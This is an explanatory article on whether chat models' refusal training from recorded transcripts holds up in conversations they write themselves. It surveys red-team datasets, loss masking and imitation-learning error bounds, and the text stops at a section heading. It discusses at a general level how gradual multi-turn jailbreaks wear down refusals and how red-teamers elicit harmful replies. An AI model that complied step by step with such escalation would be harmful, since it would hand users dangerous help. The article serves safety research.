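# Does safety training on static transcripts hold up in self-generated conversations?

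## What are static transcripts, self-generated conversations and exposure bias?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text, and a chat model is one that developers have trained further to answer people in conversation. Part of this further training is safety training, which teaches the model to decline requests for help with serious harm and to keep its other answers harmless. Much of the safety training uses static transcripts, which are recorded conversations. People or other models wrote the earlier turns, which stay fixed while the model trains. In use, the model instead responds to a conversation in which it wrote all the earlier assistant turns itself. Safe behaviour learned from transcripts may not carry over to these conversations. This worry goes back to older research on text generation, which calls it exposure bias.

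### How a chat model writes

A language model produces text in small units called tokens, each a word or a piece of one. At every step it takes in all the text so far and computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, usually by a weighted draw, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product of small steps:

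$$p(w_1,\dots,w_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

Everything to the right of the bar is the history, also called the state.

A conversation works the same way on a larger scale. The software joins the user's messages and the model's replies into one sequence, with markers that show whose turn it is. Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, write the history at turn *h* as $s_h=\{x_1,y_1,\dots,x_{h-1},y_{h-1},x_h\}$, where each *x* is a user message and each *y* a reply. The model draws its reply $y_h$ from probabilities that depend on $s_h$. The next history includes that reply word for word, followed by the user's next message, which also depends on the reply.

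### How developers train it

A language model first learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it to act as an assistant. Developers adjust the model to make the assistant's recorded words in example conversations more probable. The user's words remain in the history, but the model is not trained to predict them. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers can train on every assistant turn in a conversation or only the last.

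In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose the better of two replies, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The chat model then writes its own replies, and training makes those the reward model scores highly more probable. Direct preference optimisation, a common shortcut, skips the separate reward model and trains the chat model directly on pairs of better and worse replies.

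Refusal training applies these methods to requests that a model should decline. Developers train the model on examples that pair such requests with refusals, or reward it for declining. Harmlessness training is broader and also covers insulting, biased or dangerous answers to requests that look innocent. Developers usually combine it with helpfulness training, because a model that declines every request is harmless but useless.

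### Three ways to train on one conversation

A recorded conversation might have four turns. A diner asks what a 15% tip on an $80 meal comes to, and the assistant answers $12. The diner then asks for the total, and the assistant answers $92.

One way to use this record is to train the model to imitate all of it. Training presents the first question and raises the probability of the recorded answer, then presents the exchange through the second question and raises the probability of "$92". The model writes neither answer. Even if it would have answered the first question with $14, the history before the second answer contains the transcript's $12. In this method, called teacher forcing, the model learns to predict each token from the correct earlier tokens, whatever it would have written in their place. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) credits the term to a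 1989 paper by Williams and Zipser.

Static-history training keeps the first three turns as they are, treats them as one long prompt, and has the model write the last turn. A reward model scores that reply. Training then discards the reply and takes the next prompt from the dataset, regardless of what the model said. Gao and colleagues describe this as a standard way to extend single-turn RLHF to longer dialogues. Their example is Anthropic's collection of helpful and harmless conversations, which is relevant here because harmlessness was one of its two purposes.

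In live training the model gives both answers. If it says $14, the diner may ask whether the total is $94 or object that the sum looks wrong. The model must then reply to a history that contains its own mistake and the user's reaction, and training can reward it for correcting the mistake and penalise it for going along with it. The recorded conversation never put the model in this position. Because people are slow and expensive, developers often have another model, called a user simulator, play the diner.

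| Set-up | First assistant turn | Second assistant turn | What training does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the transcript | Transcript | Transcript | Makes the recorded answers more probable |
| Static-history training | Transcript | Model | Scores the model's last answer |
| Live training | Model | Model | Scores the conversation or its outcome |

*From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between static-history and live training, calling them "Static Context RL" and "Interactive RL". It adds that a simulator introduces its own mismatch, because it may accept a bad answer that a real person would reject, and the model then learns to give answers that satisfy the simulator. To illustrate the problem with static histories, the paper supposes that a model trained on them has seen only perfect, expert-guided conversations.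 That is too strong as a general description, since recorded assistants also make mistakes, and a transcript in which one errs and then recovers can teach something about recovery. But static histories cannot supply a reliable sample of the mistakes made by the model being trained.

Actual methods don't always fit these categories neatly. Direct preference optimisation belongs to the RLHF family, but it can run on pairs of recorded replies, without the model writing anything. Gao and colleagues tested one variant in which the conversation starts from a recorded history and continues live to the end, and another in which the model holds the whole conversation but training adjusts only its final reply. In a further experiment, they fixed the user's questions in advance while the model gave its own answers throughout. A label such as "multi-turn training" is therefore not enough to show who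 wrote the assistant turns in the history or which turns the training adjusts.

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a system's way of choosing its actions. Data are on-policy if they come from the current model and off-policy if they come from people or another model. In static-history training, the model writes an on-policy reply to an off-policy history.

### Where the term comes from

*Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) described the mismatch before it was called exposure bias. The paper studied an earlier kind of network on tasks such as captioning images. During training, the network always received the true previous token, but in use it received the one it had just generated. An early mistake could then lead to a situation the network had never met in training, where further mistakes were likely.

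Their speech experiment shows how large the effect can get. The network had to label each short slice of a recording, given the sound so far and the previous label. It mislabelled 15.0% of the slices when given the correct previous labels and 46.0% when using its own. The two figures come from different sets of recordings, but that explains little of the gap, since a network trained only on its own labels mislabelled 34.6% and 35.8% of the slices in the same two sets. Bengio and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to rely on the previous label and neglect the sound, because neighbouring slices in this task mostly share a label. This is an extreme case, so the 46.0% is not a good guide to how language models typically perform.

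Their remedy, scheduled sampling, randomly chooses at each token during training whether the network sees the true previous token or its own guess. The network sees its own guesses more often as training proceeds. A network that saw only its own guesses from the start scored 49.7 on a standard measure of captioning, compared with 89.5 for ordinary training.

A few months later, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) named the problem "exposure bias" in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*. They meant that a model in training sees only recorded text and never has to continue from words it chose itself. They also found a flaw in coin-flipping remedies, which is that the recorded next word may no longer fit after the model has chosen some of the earlier words. Suppose the correct sentence is "I took a long walk" and the model has so far written "I took a walk". The fifth word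 of the correct sentence is "walk", so training pushes the model to write "walk" again.

The same difficulty arises with whole conversations. Once the model has told the diner $14, the recorded reply "$92" gives the right total but contradicts the earlier answer without explanation. A good reply would admit the mistake. Live training therefore generally relies on a judge or a reward instead of a recorded answer, which makes it cost more.

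Ranzato and colleagues studied short outputs such as captions, summaries and translated sentences. Wang, Yuan and colleagues apply the idea to dialogue, where training and use differ at two levels. Within a reply, each token follows recorded tokens in training but the model's own tokens in use. The same mismatch occurs across turns, between recorded assistant turns and the model's own. Imitating a transcript leaves both mismatches in place. Static-history training removes only the mismatch within the final reply, because the model writes that reply from its own tokens. A developer can therefore truthfully say that a model trained on its own output, even though someone else wrote the history of every conversation it trained on.

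Some writers also use "exposure bias" to mean the mismatch between training and use, while others mean the damage they expect from it. He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, insisted on keeping these apart. The mismatch follows from the training procedure, but researchers have to measure whether it does harm and whether that harm grows as the text gets longer. He, Zhang and colleagues found little harm, and Arora and colleagues later found a good deal. Their disagreement bears directly on how much to worry about safety training.

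### Three questions to keep apart

**Are the model's own histories different from those in training?** In one sense the answer is nearly always yes. Wang, Yuan and colleagues measure the gap at turn *t* as

$$\Delta_t=\lVert d_t^{\pi}-d_t^{\text{data}}\rVert_1$$

Here $d_t^{\pi}$ gives the probability of each possible history when the model itself converses, and $d_t^{\text{data}}$ gives the same for the recorded conversations. The measure sums the absolute differences between them over all histories. The result is 0 if the two match exactly and 2 if they share no history. But long conversations almost never repeat word for word, so even two competent assistants would end up close to 2, and a large gap is therefore weak evidence of a problem. The differences that matter are those that change how the model responds, such as histories in which an assistant has already given half of a dangerous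 answer, if the training data rarely contain them.

**Does the difference make the model less safe?** It does not have to, because a model may handle unfamiliar histories as well as familiar ones, or return to good behaviour after a bad turn. The theory of compounding error, in which early errors lead to histories that produce more errors, describes a worst case but does not predict that it will happen. Results on text quality apply only partly to safety, because a model can remain fluent and coherent after an odd history and still comply with a request it would have refused at the start. The practical test is whether the model still refuses, especially when a user works towards a forbidden request in small steps, each building on the model's last answer, as in a gradual multi-turn jailbreak.

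A language model has no record of having written a reply apart from the text itself. Given the same tokens, the same model computes the same probabilities, whoever wrote them. Authorship can therefore affect the model's next reply only through traces in the text, such as phrasing the model is likely to produce.

Such traces exist, and models respond to them. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) had five chat models answer the same 20 prompts, then measured the entropy of each model's predictions as it read all the answers. Entropy is low when a model puts most of its probability on a few next tokens. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own text. The difference was close to zero in models of about 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats, the unit of entropy used there, at about 70 billion. Before its chat training,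 Llama-3.1-70B did not have lower entropy on the chat version's text than on the other models' text. Part of the explanation seems to be simply that a model assigns high probability to its own words, and G. and Lindsey found that unsurprising input makes the next prediction more confident. These results don't show how refusals are affected, but they do mean we can't assume that a reply borrowed from another model will have the same effect on what follows as the model's own reply, even when the two sound alike.

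Tests have the same problem as training, because evaluators often insert assistant turns that the model never wrote. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted turns expressing harmless preferences, such as preferring independent games to blockbusters. A style unlike the model's own mainly affected whether it flagged the insertion when asked, while an opinion unlike its own mainly affected whether it went back to its usual answer. An experimenter who wants to isolate the effect of authorship therefore has to keep the content of the earlier turns the same and change only who wrote them.

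## Which conversations does safety training actually contain?

Every refusal example needs a harmful request and a reply, and a multi-turn example also needs the earlier conversation. Anthropic published the procedures and counts for its early training recipes, which show who wrote each part. People wrote many of the user messages, and models wrote the assistant messages.

### Anthropic's red-team dialogues

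Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, collected 38,961 red-team dialogues, in which crowdworkers tried to make an assistant behave badly. At each turn the worker wrote a message, read two replies from the model and picked the more harmful one, and the conversation continued from that reply. The researchers asked for four turns, and most conversations had between one and four. Each choice also produced a training example, which contained the conversation so far and the two replies, with one marked as more harmful.

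These conversations were originally live, with the worker reacting to the model's last answer and the model answering a history that contained its own words. They became static transcripts once the researchers saved them for training. The worker always kept the worse of two replies, so the data is not an ordinary sample of the model's behaviour and has many histories in which an assistant has already started to go wrong.

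A bigger limitation is which model wrote the replies. The largest group of attacks (17,739) targeted a 52-billion-parameter model that had been steered towards good behaviour with 14 sample conversations, without RLHF. Ganguli and colleagues trained their harmlessness preference model, a reward model that scores replies for harm, on comparisons from this group. They also gathered 7,871 attacks on models that had been through RLHF, but did not train the preference model on them. A safety-trained model answers the same opening messages differently, so its conversations soon diverge from the ones in the training set. The attacks also came from a narrow group of people, with about 50 of the 324 workers producing some 80% of them. The researchers' own informal testing found successful role-play attacks that the dataset lacked.

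Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the models that Anthropic trained on such data. They collected it in three stages, each with a better assistant than the last:

| Assistant that talked to the workers | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-team comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, before RLHF | 44,000 | 42,000 |
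| Starting model, showing only its best-scoring replies | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| RLHF models, replaced about once a week | 22,000 | 0 |

The last row is an early case of iterated data collection. In weekly rounds over about five weeks, Anthropic's researchers trained the best model they could, had workers talk to it, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and trained a new preference model and a new chat model on the result. This keeps the histories close to what the current model produces. It also seemed to work, since workers preferred a model trained on a mixture of data from all three stages to one trained on the same amount of data from the first stage alone. But that experiment covered only helpfulness, and the weekly rounds gathered no red-team data. About 95% of the red-team comparisons came from the starting model, so the histories for harmlessness stayed largely as they were.

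A conversation in this collection typically yielded about four comparisons, which implies that roughly three in four comparisons had at least one earlier assistant turn in the history. By that measure, the early data were mostly multi-turn. The preference model predicted workers' choices slightly more accurately on the first turn, and its accuracy stayed nearly constant after that.

The later turns lacked good answers because workers kept choosing the more harmful reply. So the model saw what to avoid deep in a conversation but seldom what to do instead. Flat refusals already scored well, and Bai and colleagues concluded that their models never learned a more sophisticated response to a harmful request beyond the first turn, such as explaining the objection and trying to talk the user out of the plan. They advised others to have workers pick the better reply, although some workers in early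 trials had found it confusing to try to elicit harmful output while choosing the least harmful answer.

### Models take over the writing

*Constitutional AI* (2022), also from Anthropic, replaced human judgements of harm with a model's judgements based on a list of principles. It started from 182,831 red-team prompts, which are partial conversations that end with a user's message. People wrote 42,496 of them, and a pretrained language model generated the other 140,335 by continuing from examples. A conversation with several user messages gives one prompt for each point where the assistant has to reply.

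A model trained only to be helpful answered each prompt, then criticised and rewrote its answer four times. The researchers fine-tuned a different, pretrained model on the original prompts paired with the rewritten answers. They left the earlier turns unchanged, including any harmful ones. The fine-tuned model therefore learned from another model's replies, in conversations whose earlier turns might have come from a third model.

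In the next stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two replies to each prompt, another model chose the less harmful one, and these choices were used to train a preference model for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning started from the same fine-tuned model, because the researchers expected a preference model to work best on replies like those it had learned from. They did not apply this reasoning to the conversation histories. Reinforcement learning added 491,142 model-generated red-team prompts, which reduced the human-written share to about 6%. The paper proposed automated rounds of new data collection as future work.

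### Which assistant turns count

Developers use a loss mask to choose which assistant turns in a transcript the model imitates. The loss is the quantity that training reduces, and for imitation it is

$$L=-\sum_{t} m_t\,\log p(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

where $m_t$ is 1 for a token the model should learn to produce and 0 for one it should only read. The user's tokens get 0. Suppose that in a recorded attack the assistant first gives harmless background, then goes somewhat too far, and finally refuses. If every assistant token gets 1, training makes the refusal more likely but also makes the slip before it more likely. Imitating a whole transcript of a successful attack would mostly teach the model to give in.

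One solution is to train only on the last reply. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes this for Beam, a recent language model whose safety data include single-turn and multi-turn examples. The developers rewrote and trained on only the final turn, so they could keep histories in which an assistant has behaved badly, and the model can learn to refuse after them. Some developers write the bad start on purpose. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026), a model continues from a prewritten harmful line of reasoning and turns it towards a safe answer.

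The drawback is that the mask also keeps the model from learning how to handle the earlier turns. In the example above, the model learns to refuse the third message but not how it should have answered the second, where the attack could have ended sooner. Developers can avoid this by cutting the transcript after the second message and supplying a better reply there. Constitutional AI has the same effect because it makes one prompt from each user message.

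Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SaFeR-Steer*, took the opposite approach for models that handle images as well as text. They trained on every assistant turn, but only in dialogues where each turn passed a safety threshold and the turns were helpful on average. One model generated escalating attacks and a stronger model wrote careful answers. After filtering, 12,934 dialogues remained, with an average of 6.23 turns. Because these dialogues contain no harmful replies, the model has none to imitate, but at this stage it also isn't trained on what to do after a bad reply of its own. Hu and colleagues therefore follow this stage with live training.

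Preference training concentrates on the last turn even without a mask. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), describes multi-turn pairs that differ only in their final reply, so that nobody has to weigh a good second turn against a bad third one. If both replies $y^+$ and $y^-$ follow the same history $s$, then

$$\log p(s,y^{+})-\log p(s,y^{-})=\log p(y^{+}\mid s)-\log p(y^{-}\mid s)$$

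When the two conversations in a preference pair differ only in the last assistant turn, the probability of their shared history cancels out. Direct preference optimisation depends on the difference between the two conversations' log-probabilities, so these pairs provide no training signal about the earlier assistant turns. In *MTSA*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) object to training only on the last turn because, they argue, harm builds up over a conversation. They expect safety learned only at the end to generalise poorly.

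### Fresh replies to stored histories

Reinforcement learning doesn't train a model to imitate harmful turns, because it rewards the model's own replies. Bai and colleagues applied it to static conversation histories. They took about 137,000 prompts from their comparison data, added 369,000 that a large model had written, and had the chat model write one new reply to each. The assistant turns in the recorded histories still came from the older models that had talked to the workers.

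Many later safety recipes still train on replies generated by the model itself, but use prompts with little or no conversation history. In the safety experiment from *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), a 4-billion-parameter model wrote eight replies to each harmful prompt drawn from WildJailbreak, a public collection of direct and disguised harmful requests. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) uses on-policy replies in supervised fine-tuning too. The model being trained samples three answers to each harmful prompt and two to each benign one, and writes another refusal when given a special instruction.

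If the prompt is a single message, the model writes the whole assistant side of the conversation. But the conversation ends after that one reply, so the model gets no practice at answering a user who has read its reply and sent a follow-up.

On-policy data can also become off-policy. Ai2 built preference pairs for its earlier OLMo 2 model from that model's own replies. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reused all 378,301 pairs to train other models, for which they were off-policy. The same happens on a smaller scale whenever a model keeps training on replies it sampled at the start, because its behaviour changes as it trains.

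### The make-up of recent safety data

Olmo 3 is the clearest example of a complete recent training recipe because Ai2 publishes the data. The counts below are for the 2025 Instruct version, which answers without a long chain of reasoning first.

| | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference pairs |
|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 2,152,112 | 259,922 |
| From safety datasets | 110,295 (5.1%) | 26,671 (10.3%) |
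| Listed as multi-turn | No separate category | 10,000 (3.8%) |

The report does not state how many of the safety prompts have more than one turn. Most are probably single-turn, since *TurnWise* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026), written by a team that includes several people at Ai2, describes open recipes, including Olmo's, as primarily single-turn data. The paper also observes that developers add multi-turn data without systematically studying what it contributes.

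Olmo 3's multi-turn data serve other purposes. The fine-tuning set draws on 200,000 simulated conversations involving software tools, 42.3% of which contain several user messages. Other language models wrote the user messages, the assistant's replies and the tools' responses. The 10,000 multi-turn preference pairs extend general prompts and carry no safety label. Half come from self-talk, in which a language model invents the user's follow-up requests. For the other half, Ai2 placed related questions or paraphrases, each generated independently, before the original prompt. The user's later messages in this half therefore do not depend on the assistant's earlier answers, whereas a gradual jailbreak relies on that dependence.

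Graf and colleagues also tested how well the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model answers in later turns. A judge compared its answer at the end of a multi-turn conversation with its answer to the same request asked alone, and preferred the multi-turn answer 38.9% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. This test measures answer quality and does not directly measure refusals. It also uses static histories, because GPT-4 had written the earlier assistant turns.

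Olmo 3 seems to have learned to refuse mainly by imitation, during supervised fine-tuning. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) measured how often the 7-billion-parameter model gave unsafe answers at each stage of training. On SORRY-Bench, a set of requests that a model should decline, the rate was 39.0% before any chat training, 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning and 3.9% at the end. On a second test, AILuminate, it was 35.4%, then 4.8%, then 9.8%. The rate rose during preference training, and reinforcement learning did not bring it back to its lowest point. Ai2's own safety score for this model also fell slightly, from 89.5 after fine-tuning to 87.6 at the end. Ai2 describes the reinforcement learning data as general chat, mathematics and code, so this stage was hardly designed to teach refusal. The released versions differ in data as well as method, so the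 figures cannot show that on-policy training, in which the model writes its own replies, weakens safety. They do show that the model did not learn to decline during that part of training.

Papers on multi-turn safety describe a similar pattern in the wider field. Guo and colleagues wrote in 2025 that safety methods concentrate on single exchanges, and Hu and colleagues found in 2026 that single-turn data and dialogues built from fixed templates still dominate. Two of the image-and-text safety datasets they list, with 100,788 and 30,000 examples, contain no multi-turn conversations. Both groups propose multi-turn methods, which gives them a reason to stress the gap, but the Olmo counts partly support their claims. In *TRACE*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) also observe that common training objectives score whole replies to fixed contexts. But they try to improve multi-turn safety using only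 single-turn examples, so a developer with little multi-turn data has not necessarily ignored the problem.

### Fresh attacks and live conversations

Beam's developers used iterated collection for safety, unlike Anthropic in its weekly rounds in 2022. In each round they trained a model, generated prompts that drew harmful answers or needless refusals from it, and added the successful attacks to the next round's data. The attacks therefore reflect the weaknesses of a recent model. But the model is still trained only on the last turn of stored conversations, and it has changed again by the time they are used. Single-turn and multi-turn safety examples together made up 1.6% of the fine-tuning set for this stage.

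Researchers have also trained models on conversations generated entirely during training. Guo and colleagues had an attacking model talk to a target model for up to five rounds, and used the conversations to improve both. They repeated this three times, each time sampling 600 harmful goals and 1,000 harmless prompts. At first the target model was so unsafe that they had to rewrite its harmful replies with the help of a safety instruction. Later it supplied both the better and the worse replies itself. To compare two replies at the same turn, they continued the conversation from each and scored how it ended.

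In the live stage of Hu and colleagues' method, a "tutor" model reads and scores each reply, then writes the next attack in response. Training then adjusts every assistant turn. The reward depends partly on the worst turn, so one harmful reply lowers it even if the other replies are good. Both groups report safer models. Their experiments used models of 3 to 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and do not show that developers of leading models train this way.

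Anthropic's detailed counts date from 2022, and Ai2's open recipe is weak evidence of what Anthropic, OpenAI or Google do now. Those three companies' current models may have had far more multi-turn safety training than Olmo 3, or live training of the kind Hu and colleagues tested. Even if a developer said that a model had "multi-turn safety training", we still wouldn't know who wrote the earlier assistant turns or how long before training they were written.

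In the open recipes, the typical safety example seems to be one request followed by one answer. Calling this data "static" is accurate but slightly misleading, because the word suggests long recorded conversations with some other assistant. A model trained on single exchanges has had little practice at refusing late in any conversation, whoever wrote the earlier turns. This complicates the case for live training, because a model that does better after live multi-turn training than after single-turn training may have benefited from seeing its own replies in the history or simply from seeing longer conversations. To separate the two, researchers need a comparison model trained on recorded conversations of the same length and subject matter. If that model refuses just as well, developers could fix much of the problem with better transcripts.

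## Why might a model trained on fixed histories fail on its own?

The theory behind exposure bias comes from imitation learning, which trains a machine to copy an expert's recorded decisions. A standard example is a car that learns to steer from recordings of a skilled driver. The driver keeps to the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain few views from the edge of the road. If the car drifts slightly, it has to steer from a position it has hardly seen, which makes a second error more likely. The simplest training method, behaviour cloning, treats each recorded pair of situation and decision as a separate example, so it does not account for how each decision changes the situations that follow.

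Gao and colleagues describe conversation in the same terms, with the history as the state and the reply as the action. Arora and colleagues do the same for single tokens, and show that teacher forcing is behaviour cloning with a particular measure of error. In both cases, the expert is whoever wrote the assistant's side of the transcripts. The theory's guarantees are relative to this expert, so they mean little when the expert was a careless assistant, as in the red-team dialogues where workers always kept the more harmful reply.

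### From one error to many

Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the total loss from behaviour cloning can grow with the square of the length of the task. Suppose a conversation has *T* turns, each with a loss between 0, if all is well, and 1. Let $e_i$ be the probability that the model's reply at turn *i* departs from the expert's when the model is given the expert's history, and let *e* be the average of these probabilities. The model then holds the conversation itself.

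Until its first departure, the model has done exactly what the expert would have done. Its histories are the expert's histories, and the measured probabilities still apply. The chance that it has departed by turn *t* is therefore at most $e_1+\dots+e_t$. After a departure it may be in histories that nobody measured, so the argument assumes the worst, a cost of 1 in that turn and every later one. Adding up the turns gives

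$$\text{extra cost}\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{t}e_i\;=\;\sum_{i=1}^{T}(T-i+1)\,e_i\;\le\;T^2e$$

In the middle expression, early errors matter most because a departure in the first turn can spoil all *T* turns, while one in the last turn can spoil only that turn. Wang and colleagues derive nearly the same sum for dialogue and conclude that errors in static-history training compound quadratically. But the sum is an upper limit, so a model whose errors do not compound at all would also satisfy it.

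If the model errs as often on its own histories as on the expert's, the total is *Te*. Arora and colleagues therefore place the total between *Te* and *T²e*. The lower figure is a baseline if errors don't accumulate, but it isn't a proven minimum, because a model could do better on its own histories, for instance by steering conversations towards subjects it handles well.

The growth allowed by the upper limit can actually occur. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) cites a sequence-prediction problem in which total mistakes grow with the square of the length while *e* is small. The paper's formula for this problem fits a chain of yes-or-no predictions in which one wrong answer makes all the following answers wrong until a second error cancels the first. With an error rate of 1%, the formula gives about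 29 mistakes in 100 steps instead of 1. The total grows this way only if an error leads to histories the model handles badly and the model has no reliable way to recover.

### Ten turns at a 1% risk

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of giving a harmful reply in each turn of a ten-turn conversation, as long as it has not yet given one. What happens after a harmful reply makes a large difference to how many of them to expect:

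| After a harmful reply | Expected harmful turns | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| The risk is 1% again in the next turn | 0.10 | 9.6% |
| The model recovers half the time | 0.18 | 9.6% |
| The model never recovers | 0.53 | 9.6% |

In the first case, the expected number of harmful replies is ten times 1%, or 0.10. In the second, each harmful turn has a 50% chance of leading to another. In the third, the reply at turn *t* is harmful if the model has failed by then, which has probability $1-0.99^t$. These probabilities add up to 0.53 over the ten turns. The theoretical limits for this example are 0.10 and 1.00. The third case reaches only about half the upper limit because the first failure comes, on average, around the middle of the conversation.

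The last column is the same for every case because the cases differ only in what follows the first failure. The chance of at least one failure over ten turns is $1-0.99^{10}$, or 9.6%, compared with 4.9% over five turns and 18.2% over twenty. An attack success rate that rises with the number of turns is therefore not evidence of exposure bias by itself, because a model that handles every history equally well is also more likely to fail at least once over more turns.

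Suppose the model also has a 5% chance in each turn of making a mild concession, such as agreeing to discuss a forbidden subject in outline. The concession is harmless in itself, but it raises the risk of a harmful reply to 10% in every later turn. The chance of at least one harmful reply in ten turns then rises from 9.6% to about 22%.

A developer should worry about this pattern, which a test on transcripts could easily miss. If the recorded assistant never makes concessions and the test counts only harmful replies, the measured risk is 1% per turn. The developer might then expect at most 10% of ten-turn conversations to go wrong, but 22% do. The theorem still holds, because a concession is also a departure from the expert. With concessions included, the error rate on the transcripts is about 6% per turn, and the limit on the chance of any departure over ten turns is 60%. But the rate of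 harmful replies on transcripts does not, by itself, limit how often the model will give them in its own conversations.

By contrast, counting every departure, even a difference in wording, would make the limit useless, because two good assistants rarely use the same words and *e* would be close to 1. A useful measure has to count only the differences that change what happens later, and nobody can be sure in advance which ones those are.

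The risk at each turn among conversations that have not yet failed is a better sign of compounding than the overall success rate. This risk stays at 1% in the three cases in the table, but with concessions it climbs from 1% in the first turn to about 3.6% in the tenth. The measure can still mislead. A user who escalates makes harder requests in later turns, which raises the risk even without compounding. The conversations most likely to fail also tend to do so early and drop out of the later figures, which lowers the measured risk.

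### Corrections on the learner's own histories

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). A model first learns to imitate the expert's recordings. It then acts on its own, and for every state it reaches, the expert supplies the action they would have taken there. A new model trains on these corrections together with the earlier data, and the cycle repeats. In the early rounds the expert can also take some of the actions, because a poor first model might otherwise mostly visit states that a better one would never reach.

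In a conversation, the expert could be a person or a stronger model. DAgger avoids the problem of recorded answers that no longer fit, because the expert writes a new reply to whatever the model has said.

DAgger's guarantee is that, after enough rounds, at least one of the models has an extra cost of no more than about

$$u\,T\,e'$$

plus a constant. Here *e′* is the error rate that the best single model could achieve on all the histories collected during training. The factor *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. When the expert can repair a mistake within a few turns, *u* is small and the cost grows in proportion to *T*. When mistakes cannot be undone, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the advantage over behaviour cloning may disappear.

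Whether an assistant can undo a harmful reply depends on how harm is measured. If it is measured by the number of harmful turns, an expert can always refuse at the next turn, so *u* is about 1. But if the reply gave the user instructions they can act on, the assistant can't take them back in a later turn.

Researchers have recently revived the method for language-model agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) had a weaker "student" model start fixing a software bug, then handed the task to a stronger "teacher" model at a randomly chosen point. In one run, the student spent 29 turns failing to find the bug before the teacher took over and fixed it. The researchers kept only runs whose final code passed its tests, and trained the student only on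 the teacher's turns. On a standard set of real bugs, this gave a relative improvement over ordinary imitation of 14% for a model with 7 billion parameters and 13% for one with 32 billion. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026), the student and teacher instead alternate turn by turn, and the teacher supplies the right action at every turn.

Lauffer and colleagues' method lacks DAgger's formal guarantee because the stronger model writes part of the history after the handover. They also found that training the student on its own complete runs, even successful ones, could make it much worse, partly because the student tended to get stuck in loops, such as reading the same file repeatedly. Training helped when a history written by the student was followed by a better continuation than the student would have written.

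Beam's safety training uses rewritten final replies after bad histories. This is similar to DAgger, but it comes close only if the current model wrote the bad turns.

### When transcripts are enough

The *T²e* limit takes the error rate as given and assumes nothing about how the model learned. Later theory asks what training on transcripts can itself guarantee, and the answer is sometimes much better. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, restate an earlier theorem in which the length of the conversation drops out altogether. If one of the models that training can choose from matches the expert exactly, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ ordinary next-token training finds a model for which

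$$D^2\le\frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

*D* is the Hellinger distance, which measures how much the model's probabilities for whole sequences differ from the expert's and is 0 when they are identical. Here *n* is the number of transcripts, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate models. Neither *T* nor the number of tokens appears in the formula.

Next-token training scores a model on the log probability it assigns to each token, and these add up to the log probability of the whole text. Fitting each token therefore fits the distribution of complete sequences, and a model that has this distribution nearly right cannot be badly wrong about the later parts. If a conversation scores 1 when it contains no harmful reply and 0 otherwise, then by a companion result the model's average score is at most *D* below the expert's, however long the conversations are. This is consistent with the earlier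 bound because a fixed number of longer transcripts also provides more examples, so the error per turn can fall as the length grows.

When no available model can match the expert, the dependence on length returns. Rohatgi and colleagues show that even if the best available model has a squared distance of only $\varepsilon^2$, next-token training may choose one whose squared distance grows roughly as $\varepsilon^2$ times the length, which eventually makes the guarantee meaningless. They prove that, in the worst case, any method that adds up a separate loss for each step has this weakness, including methods that collect corrections on the learner's own states. A different method avoids it in principle but takes too much computation to be practical.

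Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) argued in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* that robotics researchers see little compounding of errors on standard tests because the tests are too easy and the learner can match the expert. Real tasks are often harder. How much live practice can help also depends on the assumptions. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026) cites a recent result for a setting with a corrupted expert, where offline and on-policy learning depend on length in exponentially different ways.

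The theorem assumes that the model can match the assistants in its training data, which may seem safe for large language models because they are so flexible. Its other conditions are harder to meet for refusals. It assumes that the transcripts are a fair sample of complete conversations, as long as those in use and with the same kind of users. If most safety examples contain one request and one answer, as seems to be the case in the open recipes, the theorem covers only first replies. It also assumes that the expert decided what to say from the same text the model sees.

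### Taking one's own words as evidence

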